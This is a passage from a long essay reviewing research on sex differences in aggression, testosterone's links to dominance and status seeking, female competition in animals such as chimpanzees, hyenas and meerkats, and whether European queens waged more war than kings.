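Everyday aggression differs much less between the sexes than homicide does. In 2004 the psychologist John Archer combined studies of aggression outside the laboratory and found that males were more physically aggressive by 0.33 to 0.84 standard deviations, depending on whether the reports came from the people themselves, peers, teachers or observers. The difference was smaller for verbal aggression and absent for anger.

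In 2011 Catharine Cross, Lee Copping and Anne Campbell combined the results of 277 studies of sex differences in impulsiveness. Men scored higher on sensation seeking, the appetite for thrills and novelty (*d* = 0.41), and took more risks in a behavioural test (*d* = 0.36). They had only slightly more trouble controlling their impulses in general (*d* = 0.08).

With differences of this size, most men and women still overlap, but the differences matter more among the few people far from the average. Suppose the tendency to violence follows a bell curve with the same spread in each sex, and the average man is half a standard deviation above the average woman.

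| Height of the cut-off, in standard deviations above the average woman | Women above it, per 100,000 | Men above it, per 100,000 | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 69,100 | 58% |
| 2 | 2,275 | 6,681 | 75% |
| 3 | 135 | 621 | 82% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 23.3 | 88% |

At the highest cut-off there are about seven men for every woman. If men's standard deviation is also 10% larger than women's, there are 23 men for every woman, and men's share rises to 96%. In *Does sexual selection explain human sex differences in aggression?*, Archer (2009) predicts from sexual selection, among other things, that men will vary more than women.

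The table shows that a 95% male share of killers is compatible with a moderate difference between average men and women, but it can't prove that this is why most killers are men. The calculation assumes that the curve keeps its shape four standard deviations from the mean, and that killers are the most violent people. But a killing also depends on who else is present and whether anyone has a gun.

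### Fear, brains and upbringing

In 1999 Campbell reversed Wilson and Daly's question and asked why women avoid danger. She answered that children have depended more on their mother's survival than on their father's. In the formula above, *W* is larger for a mother because if she dies, she loses the children she might have had later and perhaps some of those she already has. Wilson and Daly's account mostly concerns *g*, the prize. Archer notes that the two accounts can be complementary and make very similar predictions.

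If, as Campbell argues, women avoid fights because they have more to lose from injury, they may want status as much as men do and pursue it by safer means, such as gossip or exclusion. Archer's finding that the sexes are equally prone to anger fits this account but is also compatible with Wilson and Daly's theory. Cross and her colleagues found that women were more sensitive to punishment (*d* = 0.33) while the sexes hardly differed in sensitivity to reward (*d* = 0.01), which favours Campbell. But the sex difference in sensation seeking is easier to explain if danger brought men some reward, and Campbell's account does little to explain why jobless men kill more than employed men.

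Neuroscientists have also attributed the age pattern to brain development. In adolescence, brain circuits that respond to reward become more active while the regions involved in self-control are still maturing, as they do into the twenties. But girls' brains go through this too, so it does not by itself explain the sex difference. It also fits killing less well than reckless driving, since men older than their mid-twenties committed about half of the killings in Wilson and Daly's three samples. Selection could have made young men bold through this slow maturation, so evidence for it is not evidence against sexual selection.

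Upbringing is a more serious rival explanation. Many societies teach boys to answer insults and to fight, and mock those who won't. A father who would be horrified by a murder may still tell his son never to back down, and some sons who follow the advice will kill someone. This weakens the argument in *Substantial but Misunderstood Human Sexual Dimorphism Results Mainly From Sexual Selection* that same-sex homicide is the measure least affected by upbringing because no society condones it for either sex.

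The timing of the sex difference in aggression is better evidence. According to Archer, if boys learn to be more aggressive from social roles, the difference should start small and grow through childhood. Archer concludes that it instead appears early in life and peaks in young adulthood. Boys and girls up to the age of nine are about equally likely to be murdered, but this doesn't show when the difference begins, because most of their killers are adults in their families.

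Social role theorists can also point to men's greater size and strength, which push the sexes into different roles almost everywhere and make men's attacks more lethal. But strength matters less when the attacker has a gun. Killers used firearms in about 75% of homicides in the Americas in 2021 and 17% in Europe, Global Issues reports, but men's share of convictions was about the same in every region. If men killed more often mainly because they are stronger, women should make up a larger share of killers where guns are common.

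### Why Jamaica differs from Japan

Homicide rates vary far more between countries than the share of killers who are male. The *Global Study on Homicide* (2023), by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives rates of 53.3 per 100,000 people in Jamaica in 2022 and 0.23 in Japan in 2021, a ratio of about 230 to 1. In both countries, young men's brains are still maturing and children need their mothers, so these facts alone can explain who kills but not why killing is so much more common in Jamaica.

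Wilson and Daly's theory also implies that men's violence depends on their prospects. Where incomes are very unequal, the men at the bottom have less to lose and the winners gain more. Daly has long argued that income inequality is the leading explanation of differences in homicide rates, including in the 2016 book *Killing the Competition*. Poverty is an obvious alternative, since very unequal places are often poor as well. To separate the two, Daly, Wilson and Shawn Vasdev compared provinces in Canada in 2001, where the more unequal provinces were not the poorer ones. They found that inequality still predicted homicide.

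The criminologist William Pridemore disagreed in 2011, noting that most comparisons between countries had left out a direct measure of poverty. When Pridemore reanalysed earlier studies using infant mortality as a proxy for poverty, poverty predicted homicide and the effect of inequality largely disappeared. Changes over time also fit Daly's account poorly. In the United States, inequality rose during the 1990s while the homicide rate fell by more than 40%.

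Homicide rates also sometimes change too fast for either explanation to account for. UNODC reports that homicides in Ecuador rose by 407% between 2016 and 2022, and attributes this to competition between drug gangs. Around 70% of Jamaica's killings in 2022 involved gangs or organised crime. Inequality may help gangs find recruits, but the number of deaths also depends on what the gangs are fighting over, how well armed they are and whether the police catch the killers.

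Killings between men vary more than killings within families. Where homicide is common, as in Brazil and Jamaica, victims are overwhelmingly male, while in Japan and Germany the numbers of male and female victims are much closer. Even so, Small Arms Survey (2024) counted more male than female victims in 195 of 222 countries and territories. Femicide has also declined more slowly than homicide in general. From 2010 to 2025 its rate fell only a little over half as fast in the Americas and about two-thirds as fast in Europe, according to Global Issues' *Five women killed every hour by partners or family members* (2026). A country can therefore prevent most killings between men even though their evolutionary past stays the same. Many more of its men might have killed if they had lived in another country.

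The causes of men's fights do not clearly show that they are competing for mates. UNODC reports that deaths from cattle rustling in Kenya's North Rift rose by 170% from 2020 to 2021, as drought increased competition among herders. In India, disputes over land or property account for 16% of interpersonal murders. These conflicts seem to be about making a living, but where grooms pay for brides in cattle, raiding can also be a way to get a wife. The records do not show which motive the raiders had.

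### Violence and ambition

Homicide is a poor guide to who wants power. The typical killer Wilson and Daly studied was in his twenties, and in Detroit he was often unemployed, whereas presidents and prime ministers are usually in their fifties or sixties. In a debate that Wilson and Daly describe, critics of a single "age-crime curve" pointed out that robbery and arson peak at slightly later ages than burglary and car theft, and that white-collar crime peaks much later still. Fraud usually requires a position that takes years to reach.

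The formula for risky fights gives one reason why violence falls with age. A man who has gained rank has more to lose, so he should become more careful with his life even if he wants further rank as much as ever. The fall in violence therefore doesn't show that ambition falls too. Violence can also be low where someone is in control. Japan has the yakuza and very few murders. UNODC reports fewer violent crimes in areas of São Paulo dominated by one gang, the Primeiro Comando da Capital, probably because the gang has few rivals left to fight there.

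## Does testosterone cause dominance seeking?

Men aged 15 to 29 are among the people most likely to kill, and they have more testosterone than women or older men. They also differ from those groups in many other ways, so this alone proves little, but animal experiments gave biologists reason to take a causal link seriously. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physiologist Arnold Berthold removed both testes from young cockerels, which then did not develop normal male features or fight like other males. When he transplanted a testis from another bird, they developed normally. Geniole, Bird and colleagues note in *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (2020) that castration also reduces aggression in mice and macaques.

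Studies have not consistently supported the simplest explanation, that more testosterone makes an animal more aggressive. Some found that testosterone and aggression rose and fell together, while others found no connection.

### Surges on demand

Wingfield, Hegner and colleagues (1990), in *The "Challenge Hypothesis"*, tried to explain these results using blood samples from more than 20 species of wild birds. Outside the breeding season, a male has very little testosterone (level A). Longer days in spring raise it to a breeding baseline (level B), enough for him to make sperm, court and mate. If a rival challenges him or a female is fertile, his testosterone can rise to a maximum (level C), which makes him fight more often and more intensely. Testosterone should therefore correlate with aggression only while males are contesting territory, rank or mates.

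Testosterone sometimes rises only after a fight has begun, so the rise can't have started the fight. Wingfield (2005) describes the idea that this late rise keeps a male fighting when an intruder refuses to leave.

Staying at level C has costs. Males with high testosterone often take worse care of their chicks, and they may die sooner. Monogamous fathers should therefore reach level C only briefly, while they set up territories, meet challengers or have a fertile mate, and then fall back to level B to feed their young. Polygynous males that provide no care should stay near level C throughout the breeding season. To compare species, Wingfield and colleagues used the ratio

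$$R=\frac{C-A}{B-A}$$

In blue tits, level A is too low to detect, level B is 0.6 nanograms per millilitre and level C is 5.4, so *R* is 9. According to the hypothesis, a ratio this high indicates that males respond strongly to rivals and fertile females. But when researchers staged intrusions by a rival, the male blue tits' testosterone fell.

Goymann, Landys and Wingfield (2007), in *Distinguishing seasonal androgen responses from male-male androgen responsiveness*, therefore separated the seasonal rise in testosterone from the response to an intruder. Staged intrusions usually increased males' testosterone in species that raise several broods a year, but not in species that raise only one, even though the single-brood species had the largest seasonal rises. Wild geladas, monkeys of the Ethiopian highlands, show nearly the opposite pattern to blue tits. *Harem-holding males do not rise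 to the challenge* reports that their androgens (testosterone and related hormones) respond to social challenges but not to seasonal ones.

The supposed conflict between testosterone and fatherhood also appears less general than once thought. A 2003 comparison that accounted for how closely species are related found no effect of paternal care on *R*. *Parental care, loss of paternity and circulating levels of testosterone and corticosterone* found no sign that high testosterone interferes with care in black redstarts. One suggestion is that males become insensitive to the hormone where their chicks would die without their help. However, *Sex differences in testosterone and hematocrit levels reflect mating system differences* supports part of the original pattern, reporting that males of polygynous species have more testosterone than males of monogamous species or of species whose females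 have several mates.

### Winning and losing

*Testosterone and human aggression* (Archer 2006) adapted the hypothesis to people. In Archer's version, the rise in testosterone at puberty supports reproduction without making boys more aggressive, whereas in the "mouse model" testosterone makes males more aggressive from puberty onwards. He proposed that sexual arousal and competition cause further surges in young men, which make them readier to compete or fight, and that testosterone falls when they have children to care for. Archer judged that most of the predictions fitted the evidence, but he found little evidence that the surges make men more aggressive, which is their main proposed function.

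The sociologists Allan Mazur and Alan Booth proposed in 1998 that status and testosterone affect each other. In their account, a man's testosterone rises when he wins, which encourages him to seek another contest, and falls when he loses, which encourages him to withdraw before he gets hurt. Small early victories could then grow into a lasting difference in rank. The contest need not be physical, and testosterone can also rise without one. *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods* (Nave, Nadler and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which men's testosterone rose when they drove a sports car rather than a family sedan.

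Experiments on winning and losing have given less consistent results. *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome* reports that among women who won, those more strongly motivated by power had a larger rise in testosterone. The same was true of men who lost, which was the opposite of what an earlier experiment had found. The researchers suggest that this was because losers in the new experiment were also blasted with noise by their opponents, which may have provoked them. That would fit the challenge hypothesis, but they proposed it only after seeing the results.

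### Husbands and fathers

Fathers usually have less testosterone than single men, but for a long time researchers could not tell whether fatherhood lowered testosterone or men with less testosterone were more likely to become fathers. *Longitudinal evidence that fatherhood decreases testosterone in human males* (Gettler, McDade and colleagues, 2011) answered this question by measuring testosterone in 624 men in the Philippines at an average age of about 21 and again four and a half years later.

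Among men who were single and childless at the start of the study, those with more testosterone were more likely to have a partner and a child by the end, so low testosterone does not explain why these men became fathers. The new fathers' morning testosterone then fell by a median of 26%, and their evening testosterone by 34%. Gettler recalled in 2026 that testosterone changed very little in men who stayed single and childless.

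The cause of the fall is less clear. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had less testosterone than fathers who did none, which suggests that contact with children lowers it. But men with less testosterone may also choose to do more childcare. *Neurobiological Correlates of Fatherhood During the Postpartum Period* cites a study in which fathers with lower levels two days after the birth were more involved about 16 weeks later. Gettler, McDade and colleagues (2015) found a larger fall in evening testosterone among new fathers who did not live with their children than in the comparison group, so daily contact can't be the whole explanation. Some of the fall may be temporary, because testosterone starts to recover within days of the birth.

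The study supports the idea that men shift biologically from seeking mates to raising children. It did not test whether fathers became less interested in rank, and a man can care for a baby while still seeking promotion.

### How strong is the link with aggression?

Geniole and colleagues combined the research on testosterone and human aggression. They analyzed three kinds of evidence separately: people's usual testosterone levels, changes in those levels (mostly during competition), and experiments in which researchers gave people testosterone. The table shows how each correlated with aggression.

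| Testosterone | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | 0.054 | 0.071 | 0.002 |
| Change in level | 0.108 | 0.162 | 0.010 |
| Dose from researchers | 0.046 | 0.055 | 0.012 |

These relationships are weak. If testosterone and aggression both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.071 means that about 52% of men with above-average testosterone are also above average in aggression, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. For changes in testosterone, where the correlation is 0.162, the figure is about 55%. The difference between the two correlations could be due to chance, and the correlation for changes may be too high because the studies of men showed signs of publication bias. A study needs about 300 men to detect a correlation of 0.162 reliably, but the average study of changes had 47.

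Only the experiments can show whether testosterone causes aggression, since the two might be correlated just because an insult both raises a man's testosterone and makes him angry. The effect in the experiments was small and not statistically significant. But there were only about a dozen experiments, with very different doses and timings, so a modest effect remains possible.

Very large doses of testosterone may increase aggression. *The Role of Testosterone in the Elderly* describes a trial in which healthy men became more manic and aggressive on 600 milligrams a week. It also describes a meta-analysis of 12 trials that identified aggression as a side effect of anabolic steroids. But in men whose bodies made too little testosterone, 200 milligrams a week did not increase aggression.

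Testosterone might affect only some men. In one trial of 306 men, it increased aggression only in those with a version of the androgen receptor gene that makes the receptor more responsive. Other trials found an effect only in men who were unusually impulsive or domineering. Researchers who compare enough subgroups will usually find one in which a treatment seems to work. Geniole and colleagues, some of whom ran these trials, say that other researchers need to repeat them with large samples.

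### Generosity as a route to status

Many researchers now think testosterone makes people seek status rather than fight. On this view, it should make a man aggressive where aggression earns respect and generous where generosity does.

Much of the evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. In 2010 Christoph Eisenegger and colleagues reported that women made fairer offers after a dose of testosterone, and suggested that it made them more anxious to avoid the humiliation of a rejection. Women who believed they had received testosterone, whether or not they had, made lower offers, perhaps because of the hormone's reputation. *Testosterone Administration Decreases Generosity in the Ultimatum Game* (Zak, Kurzban and colleagues, 2009) had reported that the hormone had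 the opposite effect in 25 men, who were 27% less generous on testosterone than on a placebo.

Dreher and colleagues (2016), in *Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males*, tested the theory's predictions about both hostile and generous behaviour in 40 men. After responding to each offer, the men could pay to punish or reward the person who made it. Those given testosterone were more likely to punish, especially when their testosterone levels were high and the offer was unfair. They also rewarded generous offers more often and with larger sums. Both responses could raise a man's standing, as the theory requires, but the results could also mean that testosterone makes people react more strongly to how others treat them, whether or not they care about rank.

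Nave and colleagues measured the desire for status more directly. They gave 243 men testosterone or a placebo and asked them to choose between clothing brands of similar perceived quality but different prestige, such as Calvin Klein and Levi's. Men on testosterone had a slightly stronger preference for the prestigious brands (*d* = 0.18, *P* = 0.04).

The theory's flexibility is also its main weakness. Nave and colleagues point out that testosterone increased cooperation in one study and reduced it in another, and that both research teams attributed their result to status seeking. The theory can even accommodate submission. In *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game*, Inoue, Takahashi and colleagues (2017) found that the relationship between testosterone and behaviour depended on a man's rank in his group. That makes sense if a junior man loses status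 by defying a superior, but a theory that allows dominance, submission, generosity and meanness needs to specify in advance when each will occur.

An experiment could refute the theory by varying what earns respect. Groups of men could play the same game, some before an audience that admires generosity and others before one that admires toughness, with researchers confirming that the players know which. Testosterone should make men more generous before the first audience and less generous before the second. If it had no effect, or the same effect in both groups, the theory would be wrong about that setting. One existing result already seems to conflict with the theory. Kutlikova, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *Testosterone eliminates strategic prosocial behavior through impacting choice consistency in healthy males* that testosterone removed men's tendency to be more helpful when someone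 was watching, which is when helpfulness should most improve their reputation.

Larger studies with predictions set out in advance have not supported the theory. Massaccesi and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, used hair samples from 1,002 young adults to estimate their testosterone levels over three months. They expected people with higher testosterone to be less cooperative in games that threatened their status and more cooperative in games that did not. They found no significant association between testosterone and cooperation in either kind of game.

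Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, randomly gave 1,000 men a testosterone nasal gel or a placebo. Before looking at the data, they published nine predictions about bargaining, trust, generosity, risk and competition, none of which held. The share of men who chose to be paid by tournament rather than for each correct answer was 1.9 percentage points higher on testosterone, with a margin of error from 4.1 points lower to 7.9 points higher. If costly generosity brings more status, men on testosterone should have been more willing than men on the placebo to keep giving to charity as it became more expensive, but they were not. Testosterone also did not make domineering men in particular more eager to compete.

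The trial was 10 to 20 times larger than most earlier ones, and its results are strong evidence against all but small effects. It tested only men and a single dose, so it is little guide to what years of high testosterone might do. The men also sat at isolated computers, where there may have been little status to win. But if anonymous games are a poor test of status seeking, the earlier bargaining experiments were also weak evidence that testosterone increases it. Dreber and colleagues did not test brand preferences, so Nave and colleagues' result has yet to be tested in a trial of similar size.

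### Acting like the boss

If competition raises testosterone, men may have more of it partly because they compete more. In *Effects of gendered behavior on testosterone in women and men* (van Anders, Steiger and Goldey, 2015), trained actors played a boss firing a subordinate, once in a stereotypically masculine way and once in a stereotypically feminine way. LSA Magazine's *You've Got Male* (2016) reports that testosterone rose by about 10% in the women and by 3 or 4% in the men. The style of acting made no difference, which suggests that exercising power raised testosterone, rather than behaving in a masculine way. Van Anders and colleagues proposed that lifelong encouragement to wield power might explain part of the sex difference in testosterone.

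The experiment included only 15 women and 26 men. Stoet and Geary, in *Challenges for determining the causal effects between social behavior and testosterone*, noticed that the women's testosterone fell when they watched a travel documentary, the comparison condition, by about as much as it rose when they acted, and this fall contributed to the apparent effect of wielding power. They also objected that a few minutes of acting can't show what a lifetime of socialisation does. Even if the result is right, it could explain only a small part of the sex difference in testosterone. Men produce three to six times as much testosterone as women, so a woman whose level rose by 10% would still have well under half as much as a typical man.

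### Pinker's "testosterone-sensitive circuits"

Pinker is right that such circuits exist. Within an hour, a single dose of testosterone can change how the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear and aggression, responds to threats, in women as well as men. But this shows only that testosterone is one thing that affects these circuits. Alcohol also makes some men quicker to fight without being the source of their ambitions. The correlation between testosterone and aggression is only 0.071, so the hormone also explains very little of why one man becomes a despot or a serial killer and his neighbour does not.

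Animals and people can compete hard without high levels of testosterone. Female jacanas and black coucals fight for mates and territory with less testosterone than courting males of their species. In black redstarts, testosterone seems to matter for mating but not much for defending territory. Wei Zhongxian, a eunuch at the Chinese imperial court, dominated the Ming government in the 1620s and had his opponents tortured and killed. Testosterone could have shaped his brain before he was castrated as an adult, but he pursued power without a normal adult supply.

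The timing of testosterone surges is better evidence for Pinker's argument than the circuits. If males' testosterone rises when females are fertile and falls when there are young to feed, selection has probably tied some of their competitiveness to mating. But selection could have done this by strengthening a drive that already existed because rank brought food or safety.

Testosterone may have more to do with wanting admiration than with wanting power. Nave and colleagues also showed men advertisements that described the same products as bringing respect, bringing power or being well made. Testosterone made the men like the products more when the advertisement promised respect (*P* = 0.02), but not when it promised power or quality. This is only one experiment, and responding to an advertisement is very different from exercising power.

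## What do females compete for?

Most female mammals have little trouble finding a mate, but many go short of food. Pregnancy and milk production use a lot of energy, so how many young a female can raise often depends on what she eats. *Female competition and its evolutionary consequences in mammals* (Stockley and Bro-Jørgensen, 2011) describes females competing for food, water, nest sites, safety from predators and help with their young. In winter, high-ranking female reindeer gain weight on the better feeding grounds while low-ranking females lose it. In crowded populations of house mice, some females apparently fail to breed because they cannot get a nest site. Among captive golden lion tamarins, small monkeys that raise infants in groups, females attack intruding females more when they have more helpers to lose.

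Females sometimes compete for males too, and not only in species like jacanas, in which males care for the young. But they may be competing for what the male provides besides sperm. Fertile female baboons, for example, have large red swellings that attract males, even though sperm is unlikely to be scarce. Clutton-Brock and Huchard (2013), in *Social competition and selection in males and females*, think the most likely explanation is that females are competing for males who will protect them or their infants.

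Biologists were slow to notice competition among females. In many species, females are harder to tell apart than males and have fewer obvious scars. Observers can see a male elephant seal's success in one season, but two females who each have one pup a year look equally successful until observers have followed them for many years. In the early 1980s, the primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy argued that female primates had always been competitive and that her colleagues had overlooked it.

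Around the same time, Mary Jane West-Eberhard, a biologist who studied social wasps, developed the idea of social selection, which treats competition for mates as one kind of competition within a species. A trait that helps an animal defeat rivals can spread whether they are competing for a mate, a nest or a place in the group, so females can evolve weapons, threats and a desire for rank for much the same reasons as males.

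Clutton-Brock and Huchard accept most of this but doubt that biologists can separate social selection from selection by the environment. In a group, low-ranking animals may be the first to starve in a drought, so the drought's effect on an animal depends partly on its rank. Other biologists would widen the term "sexual selection" to include all competition over reproduction. A female hyena's fight over a carcass could then count as sexual selection, even though she is competing for food rather than a mate.

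### Rank and infant survival at Gombe

Female chimpanzees at Gombe National Park in Tanzania spend about 65% of their time alone with their young and rarely fight, so some primatologists thought rank mattered little to them. Pusey, Williams and Goodall (1997) tested this idea in *The Influence of Dominance Rank on the Reproductive Success of Female Chimpanzees*, using records from a 35-year study. Chimpanzees give a call known as a pant-grunt to those that outrank them, so the team used records of these calls to classify most of the females as high, middle or low ranking in each two-year period.

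After accounting for the mother's age, each step down in her rank, from high to middle or from middle to low, was associated with a death rate about 4.3 times as high among her offspring in their first seven years. The daughters of low-ranking females reached sexual maturity up to four years later than those of high-ranking females.

Violence explains some of the deaths. In the 1970s, a high-ranking female called Passion and her daughter Pom snatched and ate several other females' infants. But infants are vulnerable to such attacks for only a few weeks, and the difference in survival continued well beyond that. Daughters of high-ranking females also gained weight faster, which suggests that they ate better. Each female forages mainly in an area of about two square kilometres, which overlaps with other females' areas. High rank probably helps her hold a good area and eat first where areas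 overlap. Later research cited by Stockley and Bro-Jørgensen supports this explanation. It found that females whose areas contained more of their preferred foods had shorter gaps between births, and that more of their infants survived.

The samples were small, with only ten infants born to four high-ranking mothers. Pusey and colleagues also left out Gigi, an aggressive, masculine-looking female who held the highest rank but was sterile. Without her, rank accounted for 36% of the variation in how fast females produced surviving young, but with her it accounted for only 2%. Leaving her out makes sense if she was sterile by chance, but less sense if whatever made her dominant also made her sterile. *Reproductive constraints on aggressive competition in female baboons* suggests that the raised androgen levels that go with high rank might reduce a female's fertility.

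### Rank that daughters inherit

Among spotted hyenas, high-ranking females eat first at kills. They start breeding younger, wean their young sooner, breed more often and raise more surviving offspring than low-ranking females. If better access to food explains these advantages, rank should matter less when food is plentiful. Long-term records confirm this, as low-ranking females did better when prey was abundant, while high-ranking females did about equally well whether prey was abundant or scarce.

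A female hyena's rank depends more on her family than on her own strength. In hyenas, baboons and many macaques, daughters usually stay in the group where they were born, and mothers help them win contests, so daughters come to rank near their mothers. A young macaque with powerful relatives can therefore displace a larger adult. Unlike males, females often keep roughly the same rank from youth to old age.

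Mothers also try to suppress rival families. In some monkeys whose females stay in the group for life, mothers attack the daughters of lower-ranking females more than they attack the sons. Those daughters will grow up to compete with the attackers' own descendants, whereas the sons will leave the group.

High rank doesn't always bring a female more young. Shivani notes in *Dominance rank and female reproductive success* that researchers have found no link in many populations. Some of the exceptions fit the idea that rank matters because it brings food. In a group of Japanese macaques that people fed, females of all ranks had about equal reproductive success over eight years. Extreme hardship can also weaken the advantage, as when a population of yellow baboons crashed and most effects of rank on lifetime reproductive success nearly disappeared.

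The inheritance of rank weakens the case that selection has favoured ambition in these females. A timid daughter of the top hyena may do almost as well as a bold one, because her relatives will fight for her. Selection may most strongly favour a readiness to support one's own family against others.

### When one female does most of the breeding

Meerkats are small mongooses that live in groups of 3 to 50. In each group, a dominant pair produces most of the pups and the others help to raise them. *Intrasexual competition and sexual selection in cooperative mammals* (Clutton-Brock, Hodge and colleagues, 2006) describes a twelve-year study of wild meerkats in which females gained more than males from becoming dominant. Reproductive success also varied more among females than among males, the opposite of Bateman's pattern.

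English, Huchard and colleagues (2013) report in *Early growth, dominance acquisition and lifetime reproductive success* that 60 of 231 females (26%) and 48 of 159 males (30%) in the same South African population became dominant. The sexes were therefore about equally likely to become dominant, but the reproductive benefits differed. Among animals that stayed dominant for at least three months, the most successful female had 72 pups that survived to independence, compared with 31 for the most successful male. Males from other groups often overthrow a dominant male, while most dominant females keep their position until they die, so one female's pups can have several fathers.

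Female meerkats that grew fastest between the ages of one and three months were more likely to become dominant, but early growth did not affect a male's chances. The University of Cambridge's *Female meerkats compete to outgrow their sisters* reports that newly dominant meerkats gained weight for three months, and gained more if their heaviest subordinate of the same sex was close to them in weight. Dominant females also drive subordinate females out of the group and kill subordinates' pups.

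When females struggle for dominance, they seem to be competing ultimately for food rather than mates. Subordinate females usually miss the chance to breed, but subordinate meerkats are more likely to breed when food is abundant. Dwarf mongooses have a similar system, and when researchers gave subordinate females extra food, more of them became pregnant.

### Contests between males and females

Huchard, Kappeler and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, collected 253 studies of 121 primate species to find out how often males dominate females. Nearly half of all contests were between a male and a female. Males won more than 90% of these contests in 25 of the 151 populations where observers had counted the winners, and females did so in 20. In the other 106, neither sex won more than 90%.

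The last group is broad enough to include populations where males win 89% of the time. Females won 92% of contests on average in species that live in pairs and 82% in solitary species, but only 18% in species that live in groups. The results are therefore compatible with *Evolutionary Patterns of Intersexual Power* (Lewis, Kirk and Gosselin-Ildari, 2023), which found that male-biased power was the most common arrangement in primates.

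Huchard and colleagues tested five explanations for why females win more in some species than in others:

| Explanation | Support | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Females have power where they control mating | Strong | Females nearly always win in 53% of monogamous species but in no polygynous species |
| Females that compete hard with each other also win against males | Strong | Females win more where they drive other females out of the group |
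| Mothers avoid fights that endanger their infants | Partial | Females win more where mothers leave infants in nests or trees while feeding |
| Females form alliances against males | Weak | Females win no more often in species where they form alliances |
| Fights among many males push the losers below females | Weak | The number of males makes no consistent difference |

Body size is consistent with both well-supported explanations. Where males and females had similar bodies and canine teeth, females typically won 84% of contests. Once males were more than 50% heavier, the advantage shifted rapidly to them. Males in such species probably evolved to be large because they fought each other for females, and they can use the same size and teeth to dominate females. Competition for mates helps to explain why males so often have power over females in polygynous species, but not why females have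 more power where they compete hardest among themselves.

The team tested each influence separately, although many occur together. Monogamous primates, for example, usually live in pairs and have males and females of similar size. Harsh or unpredictable climates made no clear difference to female dominance. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that scarce food makes females dominant, though climate is a crude measure of the food a monkey finds. Winning conflicts is also an imperfect sign of wanting to dominate, since a male may give way to a female in the hope of mating with her later.

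### Rivalry among women

People can harm a rival without confronting her, by spreading gossip, excluding her or turning her friends against her. Psychologists call this indirect aggression. In 2005 Archer and Sarah Coyne argued that people use it to exclude a victim or lower her status when an open attack would be too risky. This fits Campbell's argument that women avoid physical danger but care no less about rank than men do. But men use indirect aggression too. In Archer's 2004 review, girls used it more than boys only in later childhood and adolescence, and the size of the difference depended on how researchers measured the aggression.

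Women also continue to compete after they have found a partner. Married mothers experience more competition with other women than married fathers do with other men (*Married women with children experience greater intrasexual competition than their male counterparts*). Some of these women may be protecting their marriages from rivals, but others may be competing for money, friends or opportunities for their children.

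Because co-wives in polygynous societies already share a husband, much of their rivalry is over what he provides. In 2005 the anthropologist William Jankowiak and colleagues surveyed 69 such societies and found that conflict between co-wives was pervasive, though some women cooperated for practical reasons. In 1997 Beverly Strassmann reported that Dogon children were much more likely to die if they lived in polygynous families, and that many Dogon suspected co-wives of poisoning each other's sons. The deaths are weak evidence of violence, because a man with many children may have less food and care to give each one. Either way, a wife who can secure more of the husband's food and care for her own children has a better chance of keeping them alive.

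Higher status may help women's children in monogamous families too. In 2020 Sarah Alami and colleagues found that in a farming and foraging community in the Bolivian Amazon, the children of politically influential women were taller and heavier for their age and less often ill, even after adjusting for income, schooling and family size. Healthy, capable women may be more likely both to gain influence and to raise healthy children, so the study can't show that influence caused the difference. But it suggests that women can benefit from status without having more mates.

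### Queens and war

Hereditary monarchy gave some women command of armies. Dube and Harish (2020) asked in *Queens* whether European states were more peaceful under queens than under kings from the fifteenth to the twentieth century. A simple comparison could mislead, because states did not get queens at random. If nobles accepted a woman only in quiet times, for example, queens would appear peaceful whatever they wanted.

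Dube and Harish therefore compared what happened when an earlier monarch's first child was a boy with what happened when it was a girl. Sons usually inherited before daughters, so a queen was less likely to come to the throne after a first-born boy. Monarchs could not choose the sex of their first child, so the comparison is something like an experiment.

Suppose that, after a first-born son, queens reign in 10 years out of 100 and the state is at war in 30. After a first-born daughter, queens reign in 30 years out of 100 and the state is at war in 34. The 20 extra years of queens' rule come with four extra years of war. If the child's sex affects war only by changing who reigns, having a queen raises the chance of war in any year by 4 ÷ 20, or 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented to illustrate the method, which economists call instrumental variables.

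The economists also compared reigns by whether an earlier monarch had a sister, since she might inherit if there was no suitable son. Having a sister is less random, because monarchs with sisters tend to come from larger families, which may also have more relatives ready to fight over the throne. The comparison therefore has to allow for the number of siblings.

Dube and Harish found that states led by queens took part in war more often than states led by kings. One possible reason is that neighbours thought queens were weak. When Charles VI of Austria died in 1740 without a son, his daughter Maria Theresa inherited his lands, and Frederick II of Prussia invaded one of them, Silesia, within two months. Unmarried queens were also more likely to be attacked than unmarried kings, which gives this explanation some support.

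But married queens were more likely to attack than married kings, and their neighbours' aggression does not easily explain this difference. Dube and Harish suggest that queens delegated more of the work of government to their spouses than kings did, and so had more capacity for war. A husband could also have ambitions of his own. Mary I of England joined a war against France in 1557 under pressure from her husband, Philip II of Spain, and lost Calais.

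The method also has a weakness, because the sex of the first child could affect war without any queen being responsible. A king without a son may leave a disputed succession, and the dispute can cause a war even if a male cousin takes the throne.

Most queens inherited their thrones, so the study is better evidence about how women used power than about how much they wanted it. That is also an advantage, because women who win elections have beaten many rivals and may be unusually ambitious. Catherine the Great, who overthrew her husband in 1762 to rule Russia, was an exception. The findings count against the idea that women with power would be reluctant to fight. Conquering a province would hardly have enabled a queen to bear more children. But if queens fought more often because their husbands helped them, kings with equally helpful wives might have fought just as often.

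### Fewer fights, different prizes

Defenders of the mating theory can reply that females compete less fiercely than males. This is true of open fights in most species. Clutton-Brock and Huchard conclude that fights between females are usually less frequent, shorter and less likely to cause serious wounds. Females also have less reason to fight over mates because they can share a male, while males cannot share a pregnancy, as *Socioecological drivers of injuries and aggression in female and male rhesus macaques* points out.

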